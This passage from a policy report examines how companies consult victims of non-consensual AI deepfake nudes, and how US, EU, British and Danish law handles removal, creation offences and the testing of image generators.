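Companies have been asking victims about these problems for years. Facebook's *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019) describes interviews with victims and their advocates in countries including Kenya, Denmark and Britain, and a meeting with more than 20 academics and nonprofit leaders. Facebook wanted to know how victims reported images and what obstacles they faced.

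Instagram, which has the same owner as Facebook, still failed P3, whose case began in 2023. She reported accounts that used her nude photos as profile pictures and sent her slurs, and Instagram replied that the accounts did not break its rules. Her case shows that a company can ask sensible questions and still reject an obvious complaint years later. It doesn't show that Facebook's research achieved nothing, because we don't know how many other victims it helped.

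Google came closer to consulting people depicted by generators when it funded fieldwork in Mexico. Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka (2026), in *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence*, report 12 interviews held between February and September 2025: six with victims, two with lawyers, two with academics and two with digital rights organisations. They also consulted a representative of UN Women and a government official. Marta Zarzycka leads research at Google, but researchers at Utrecht University recruited the participants and did the main coding of the interviews.

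Only two of the six victims had been depicted in AI deepfakes; the other four had suffered older kinds of image abuse. The article recommends building protection into generators from the start and working with local feminist organisations, but it reports no change to any Google product. The platforms that participants criticise by name belong to Meta and Telegram, and the article quotes nobody criticising Google. That may reflect where the abuse happened, but when a company funds research, there is good reason to check how the research treats that company.

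One participant, from a digital rights organisation, had dealt with Meta over its gender initiatives and called them "more of a simulation". The participant said that Meta had launched pilot programmes, but that these had not progressed and no longer seemed to exist.

A larger consultation did produce voluntary principles on image-based sexual abuse. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), a US organisation, led the working group with two other nonprofits, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative and the Center for Democracy & Technology. According to NNEDV, the group included victims' advocates, privacy experts and technology companies. Gender Matters' *Addressing Image-Based Sexual Abuse in the Global South* lists Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Discord and Hugging Face among the signatories, and calls for the Global South to be included in setting such standards.

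When companies signed, the president of the National Network to End Domestic Violence said that the next step "will be in the implementation" (NNEDV). Hugging Face is a discouraging example. AI Forensics later tried popular editing tools there, and most of them would undress a woman.

The working group also led to Branum and Kim's *Rapid Response*, a report on how platforms should handle complaints. According to Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, the report found that reporting processes can be opaque and inconsistent. The 13 people in the interview study described much the same problems, which makes it more likely that their experiences were not unusual.

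Survivors seem to have had their clearest influence on governments. Panorama Global's *From Momentum to Movement* says that survivor leaders helped shape US federal legislation and took central roles in a listening session with more than 50 speakers and representatives of ten federal agencies. Panorama Global supports survivor-led organisations, so it has an interest in emphasising their influence. Survivors also sat on an international expert group, co-chaired by UN Women and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, that drafted a model national framework on such abuse. SWGfL, the British online safety charity that organised the group, describes the draft as a basis for further consultation.

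### Four kinds of participant

Organisers who can't reach usees directly have to decide who should take part instead.

| Participant | What they can know | For whom they can speak | What taking part may cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past victims | How they found out, what they tried and how it affected them | Themselves, and other victims only in part | Privacy, time and renewed distress |
| Members of groups often targeted | Which pictures would degrade someone in their community | Themselves, or the group if it chose them | Time, and pressure to answer for everyone like them |
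| Advocates | Patterns across many cases, and how police and platforms respond | People who have authorised them | Staff time, repeated exposure to abuse, and credibility if nothing changes |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | How ordinary people weigh protection against other uses | No individual, but together roughly the population | Time, and distress for anyone with a history they have not disclosed |

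Past victims can explain harms that outsiders would overlook. P1's impersonator used a picture of her in leggings and aimed the account at Muslims who shared her nationality. She didn't mind other people seeing her dressed like that, but it was shameful in front of this audience. A moderator looking at the picture alone would have had no reason to remove it.

Victims do not all want the same thing. P5 had spent years trying to get her pictures off Tumblr, and they finally came down when Tumblr banned all nudity. Some victims might welcome such a ban everywhere. But Qiwei and colleagues regard Tumblr's ban as a collective punishment that also affected people sharing pictures consensually, and P5 herself saw being able to sext a partner again as a sign that she had healed. A company that consulted only one victim could hear support for a ban or opposition to it, depending on whom it invited.

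Taking part can be painful, especially if it means looking at the pictures again. P8 called looking at them again for a report "traumatizing". Interviewers can avoid causing much of this pain. Arora and colleagues did not ask for graphic descriptions of the images and let participants skip questions or stop. In the American study, a consultant trained in crisis counselling joined each interview, and participants could talk briefly with the interviewers before deciding whether to go ahead. The researchers later showed all participants a draft. Those who replied were pleased with how it portrayed them, and several said that reading about similar experiences had been healing.

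Members of targeted groups are easier to find than victims, but the groups are broad. In Fontana and colleagues' sample of Grok's images, about 19% of the targets appeared to be men, so a panel of only women would leave them out. The people whom users targeted by name included American entertainers, Indian actors, a Turkish media figure and a Korean pop singer. The two most frequent names each came up in only 28 of 1,526 conversations. No panel of manageable size could include someone from every background that users had targeted.

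Advocates have seen many more cases than any one victim has. A lawyer in Mexico told Arora and colleagues that victims' relatives rarely go with them to file a complaint, because they blame the victim for taking the pictures. Establishing that from interviews with individual victims would take many interviews. Advocates know less about people who never ask for help, and they can be wrong about how a platform works internally. One activist said that Instagram would not act on a reported story within the 24 hours before it disappears. Arora and colleagues treat this as a perception that may or may not match what Instagram does, though it still affects whether people report.

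Random selection avoids relying on people who come forward, but it produces few participants with relevant experience. At the 2.2% rate found in the ten-country survey, a panel of 50 would include about one victim of deepfake pornography on average, and one panel in three would include none. Random selection can also bring in people who don't know they have been depicted and people who will be depicted later. They can't give evidence about being depicted, but they have as much reason as anyone to want good rules.

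Whom to ask should therefore depend on the question. People who have filed complaints are the best judges of a complaint form. When a company decides how many harmless edits to block to prevent one abusive picture, the trade-off affects everybody, so a random panel has a better claim to be heard, provided victims and advocates explain to the panel what the abuse is like.

### Unpaid labour and decisions already made

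Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to participate to make its plans look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Much participation as work goes unnoticed. For example, hundreds of thousands of people took the photos in ImageNet, which researchers used to train image recognition systems, and online workers labelled them. Sloane and colleagues object that people often do such work without consent, acknowledgement or pay.

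In their account, consultation is usually short and controlled from above. They cite cities that require workshops before approving a building project, where the experts may treat the workshops as a formality and ignore what residents say. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides. They doubt that companies can do this well, partly because a company wants to sell one product everywhere, while the people it consulted knew about one place and one version.

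If OpenAI had consulted people about Sora's launch rules, their approval would have been out of date once the company began to accept photos of people on the user's word that those people had consented. A company should consult its participants again whenever it changes whom users can depict.

Companies should still ask depicted people. Sloane and colleagues want participation to be better, and without it engineers have to guess what a frightened person will do. They might well not guess that she would block and unblock the man who was threatening her. Some groups prefer to build something themselves. Mexican feminist activists helped to create OlimpIA, a WhatsApp chatbot that offers victims emotional support and legal and safety advice, and refers them to human advocates. Arora and colleagues present it as a success, but the testimony they quote seems to be about support from people, perhaps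 including the activist Olimpia Coral Melo, and they give no figures on whether the chatbot helps.

Pay is the simplest safeguard, though it doesn't make a company listen to participants. Qiwei and colleagues gave each participant $100 for interviews that averaged 106 minutes, or about $57 an hour. Someone who talked for four hours would have earned $25 an hour, so an hourly rate would be fairer than a fixed sum. Payment shouldn't depend on finishing the interview, or people may carry on when they would be better off stopping.

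A company that consults depicted people could publish a response to each of their recommendations before releasing its generator, saying whether it accepted the recommendation, why, and when any change would take effect. Participants could add their own comments, including any complaint that they had been ignored. This would make it harder to hold a consultation for show, although a company that didn't mind criticism could still reject every recommendation.

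The Grok case is the best argument for going further and giving participants some power to delay a release. Campaigners had warned xAI months before X gave its users the feature for altering other people's photos, but xAI lacked a reason to act on the warning. A panel that could hold up the feature would have given it one.

A panel's power to delay a release would need limits, because a few unelected people should not be able to block a useful product indefinitely. The panel might be allowed to postpone a release once, for 30 days, if the company had not answered its recommendations or if the system had failed a test that both sides agreed on in advance. An independent body should choose and pay the members, since they might hesitate to delay a release if the company could drop them from the next panel. The company would lose some money and perhaps some customers during the delay, but that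 seems reasonable when its product could make images of a stranger's body public.

### Whose agreement counts as consent

Even a well-paid panel with real power can't consent on behalf of the person depicted. Suppose 12 people, including past victims and advocates, review a photo editor and all agree that it may put people in swimwear if the user confirms that the person in the photo has consented. A man then uploads a photo of his colleague and falsely confirms that she has. She did not choose the panel or know that it had met, and she could not have withdrawn its agreement, so that agreement does not change her status as a usee.

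Sometimes one person can give permission for another. An actor can authorise an agent to negotiate for them, and parents make many decisions for a small child. In both cases the representative acts for a particular person, with whom they have a recognised relationship and to whom they usually owe some duty. Nobody on the panel has such a relationship with a woman no user has yet chosen to depict.

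A panel can help decide a generator's rules, and its support is a good reason to prefer those rules to ones that engineers wrote alone. But it can't waive a claim that belongs to somebody else. Legislators similarly make rules for millions of people who never agreed to them individually, but passing a law about burglary doesn't give anyone permission to enter your house.

A panel can also reasonably accept that some abuse will get through. The better system in the earlier worked example still made ten abusive pictures a day, and the panel might decide that this was tolerable given how many harmless edits a stricter system would block. Each person depicted would still be entitled to have the picture taken down and to ask what the company planned to do about it, and the company could not answer her just by citing the panel's approval.

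## What the law requires for people depicted without consent

A panel can't waive a person's right to have a picture taken down, but until recently people in the United States had no general right to make a platform remove a fake nude of them. In 2024, they were much more likely to get one removed by claiming to own the copyright than by objecting that it depicted them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, showed this on X with pictures of women who do not exist. They generated five images, each of a different woman nude from the waist up, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts. Writing as the women pictured, they reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual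 nudity. Fontana and colleagues cite this audit in their study of Grok.

Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement. It also temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity and did not reply to the reports. The accounts that had posted those images faced no consequences, although X's policy called for permanent suspension.

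X seems to have handled copyright reports in batches, since it removed all the pictures of each woman within minutes of each other. The 25 removals may therefore represent only five decisions. Even so, if the type of report made no difference and X acted on five batches out of ten, the chance that all five would be copyright batches is 1 in 252.

The two kinds of report differed in other ways. The copyright message was longer, because X had asked for more detail when the researchers tried a short one. On the nudity form, X asked for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have. If X ignored the nudity reports for lack of a convincing ID, it might have acted on a report from a real woman.

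### Why owning a picture counted for more than being in it

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, but not from copyright claims. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform that ignores a valid copyright complaint risks a lawsuit. In 2024, no federal law required the social media platform X to remove a nude image because the woman in it objected, and X could break its own promise to remove such images without facing a comparable penalty.

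Copyright normally belongs to whoever made the picture, so it protects depicted people only incidentally. A woman who takes a selfie owns the copyright in it, but if a colleague took the photo, the colleague owns it. She doesn't own the copyright in a generated nude of her because she didn't make it, and US law doesn't recognise copyright in a picture without a human author. She might have a claim if someone altered her own selfie, but X would pass the name and address on her complaint to the person who posted the picture.

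Copyright complaints work much less well on other sites. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked 70,502 web addresses reported for hosting intimate imagery in breach of copyright. Sites removed only 4% within 48 hours and fewer than half within 60 days. Most of the complaints came from performers protecting commercial work. The sites reported most often for non-commercial images were small. X's quick response may therefore reflect how a large American company reacts to legal risk.

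### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lets depicted people request removal without relying on copyright. It also makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, if the publisher intends harm or the publication causes it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

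Consent has to come from the person depicted, and agreeing to the creation of an image does not establish consent to its publication.

The criminal offence still does not protect many usees. It applies only to publication, so someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it private does not commit it. The Act covers only nudity and sexual acts, which excludes many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. A forgery must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person, so the offence excludes obvious fakes. The removal duty does not include this test, so it may cover obvious fakes.

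The offence may not protect a performer when someone reuses her body under another woman's face. The Act accepts a birthmark as a way of identifying someone, but the offence does not cover what a person voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting, which may include her appearance in the original film.

To request removal, the depicted person or someone she has authorised must sign a statement that she did not consent and tell the platform where to find the image. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. In the audit's preliminary tests, reporting one copy on X had left the others online. The Act does not require platforms to look for edited copies or new pictures generated from the same photo.

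The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. If a platform ignores a woman's removal request, she can complain to the FTC, but the Act does not let her sue the platform for compensation. The Act also does not require developers to assess a generator's risk to people like her before releasing it.

### How the removal duty has worked so far

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 companies, including X, Meta and Apple, to remind them of the deadline, and opened a website for complaints on the day it arrived. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells people to use that website if a platform doesn't act within 48 hours.

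Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 platforms in the week before the deadline. Reporters found some way to report a fake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store. On five they found no form that people without an account could use, although two of those companies said they would provide one from 19 May. The reporters did not test whether any platform removed images.

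The FTC has also warned operators of undressing tools. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the letters threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In its template letter, the FTC states that the letter is not a formal finding that the operator broke the law. The FTC objects that the site has no process for requesting removal of images that appear on it. A site could add a removal process and still generate undressed images of people, and that process would not help a woman whose image the site delivers privately to a user.

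In June, the Justice Department seized domains that had hosted forged sexual images and videos, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

Critics worry that platforms will remove too much. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up a reported image, but is immune from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Unlike the DMCA, the Act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting its removal. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She fears that people will use the Act against trans people, sex workers who publish consensual images, and political speech.

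That danger is real, but slowly investigating every report would defeat the purpose of a 48-hour deadline. Congress could keep the deadline and let posters appeal afterwards, because a platform can restore a picture it wrongly removed but can't make people forget a nude they have seen.

Li, who led the audit of X, welcomes the legal pressure on platforms but points out that survivors still have to search for the images, document them and report them again when they reappear (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

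### Whether new laws reduce deepfakes

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn. Because the two events came so close together, the study treats them as a single event.

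The study uses weekly data from 4chan and two unnamed sites, collected between November 2024 and September 2025. It compares each section devoted to deepfakes with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site that had followed a similar trend before the events. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the events' effect.

To test whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the procedure on the other sections as if each had been affected. On Site A, the deepfake section diverged from its control more than any of the 26 others, relative to how closely each had matched its control beforehand. That gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

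| Site and section | Weekly measure | Average gap from control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
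| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The researchers found no significant change in Site B's fakes and celebrities sections. Of the increases they attribute to the two events, the one on 4chan is the least certain, because with only nine other sections for comparison, the p-value could not have been below 0.1. The outage on 4chan from 14 to 25 April, after what the researchers call an incident, may also have affected posting habits.

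Some of the increase presumably came from former MrDeepfakes users, but they probably don't account for all of it. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, far fewer than the 737 extra posts a week on Site A alone. This comparison is rough because MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end and the sites may count posts differently.

The increases do not show that the law encouraged deepfakes. Image generators were improving rapidly in 2025, which could have raised activity in the AI sections without affecting the others. On Site A, the rise began in March, before the House vote and around a British compliance deadline. The study's main limitation is that its data end almost eight months before the removal duty took effect, so it cannot show whether compulsory removal works. It is still good evidence that passing a law and losing one large site did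 not reduce activity on the sites that remained.

The researchers also read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section and found that 86.1% asked for sexual fakes. The posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals.

Medeiros and colleagues found that many people on the forums they studied knew about the laws but were unconcerned. They argue that the laws overlook people who supply tools or teach others to use them. Such teachers were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. These data also predate the removal duty.

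### The EU: assessing harm beforehand

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to identify the groups of people likely to be affected, the harm those people might suffer, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment covers people affected by the system whether or not they use it, so the duty would suit usees well if it applied to image generators.

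The duty to carry out this assessment falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act calls them "deployers", its word for organisations and people who use an AI system in a professional capacity. Someone who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photo is therefore not a deployer. The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives benefits. Generating images is not classed as high-risk, so a company that offers an image generator to the public does not have to carry out the assessment.

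The Act also applies to "affected persons" in the EU but does not define them. Article 86 entitles them to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. This helps an applicant rejected by software, but not a woman depicted in a fake nude, because no one has made such a decision about her. She can complain to a national authority under Article 85 even if she has no account with the company, but this doesn't entitle her to compensation.

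The Act mainly requires companies to mark generated images as artificial and professional users to disclose deepfakes. These rules help viewers more than the person depicted.

The 2026 amendments banned AI undressing tools. Unlike a duty to remove images, a ban can protect a woman before anyone makes a picture and without her having to act. As Vergnolle noted, the ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, so it is too early to judge its results.

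Lawmakers have difficulty deciding which tools to ban. A ban limited to products sold for undressing people would miss face-swapping apps that can do the same thing, while a ban on anything capable of producing a nude could cover ordinary image editors. xAI has sued to block Minnesota's new ban. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) condemns undressing apps but argues that the ban is so broad that it is unconstitutional.

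The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an assessment for people like Yukari. Very large platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights and risks of gender-based violence every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This requirement should cover a button on X for altering strangers' photos, but not a small undressing site or a developer that releases a model without running a large platform.

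### Britain and Denmark

In England and Wales, it has been an offence since February 2026 to intentionally create a sexual or nude fake image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, unless the person responsible reasonably believes that the adult consents. Someone who creates such an image can be guilty even if they never share it. The police still have to learn that the image exists, so the offence may deter people more often than it leads to a conviction.

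Sharing such pictures was already a crime there. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, and to do so again before making a significant change to their service. A platform that adds an image generator therefore has to consider the people its users might depict, even those without an account.

The British government has also promised to ban undressing tools. A ban would reach suppliers, whom the creation offence mostly leaves alone.

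Denmark's government proposed a different solution in 2025, an amendment to copyright law that would let people object when someone shares a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, with an exception for satire. The amendment would give people depicted something like the legal standing that only copyright holders had in the audit of X. It would not help someone whose picture is made but never shared.

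| Law | What the depicted person can do | When it applies | Must anyone assess harm to her beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright law | Demand removal or sue, if she owns the picture | After posting | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Demand removal within 48 hours | After publication | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Nothing about a generated picture | Before use of a high-risk system | Not for image generators |
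| EU Digital Services Act | Report illegal content | Every year and before high-impact features | Yes, on very large platforms |
| Creation offence, England and Wales | Go to the police | From creation | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Report illegal content | Before significant changes to a service | Yes, on platforms where users share content |

### When the law restricts testers

Laws against making certain images can also apply to people who test whether a generator will make them. The problem is most serious with sexual images of children. If the generator produces one, the tester has an illegal image on their computer, and good intentions are not a general defence in the United States.

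Testers can reduce the risk by checking whether a filter blocks a request while the generator is turned off. They can also search the training data for known abuse images, or test separately whether a model can produce adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children. None of these methods shows directly what the whole system would produce. A model that can produce both kinds of image might combine them, or it might refuse.

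In November 2025, the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Authorisation would let specialists test the actual risk, though it would need strict rules on who sees the images and how soon testers delete them.

Testing with images of adults is easier. The American offence concerns publication, and the Act exempts good-faith disclosures with a legitimate scientific purpose. In England and Wales, where creating the image can itself be an offence, testers can use consenting volunteers or invented faces.

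Repeating the audit of X under the TAKE IT DOWN Act would be difficult with invented faces, because a valid removal request has to come from an identifiable individual or someone acting for that person. No one could make a valid request for a generated woman, so X could ignore it without breaking the law. A volunteer would be a real person, but if she had agreed to the posting, she could not truthfully state that it was non-consensual.

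The FTC could avoid this problem by requiring platforms to provide records of the requests they receive and how long each removal takes. It could then check a sample of those records with people who had made genuine requests and were willing to talk, without anyone having to post another nude.
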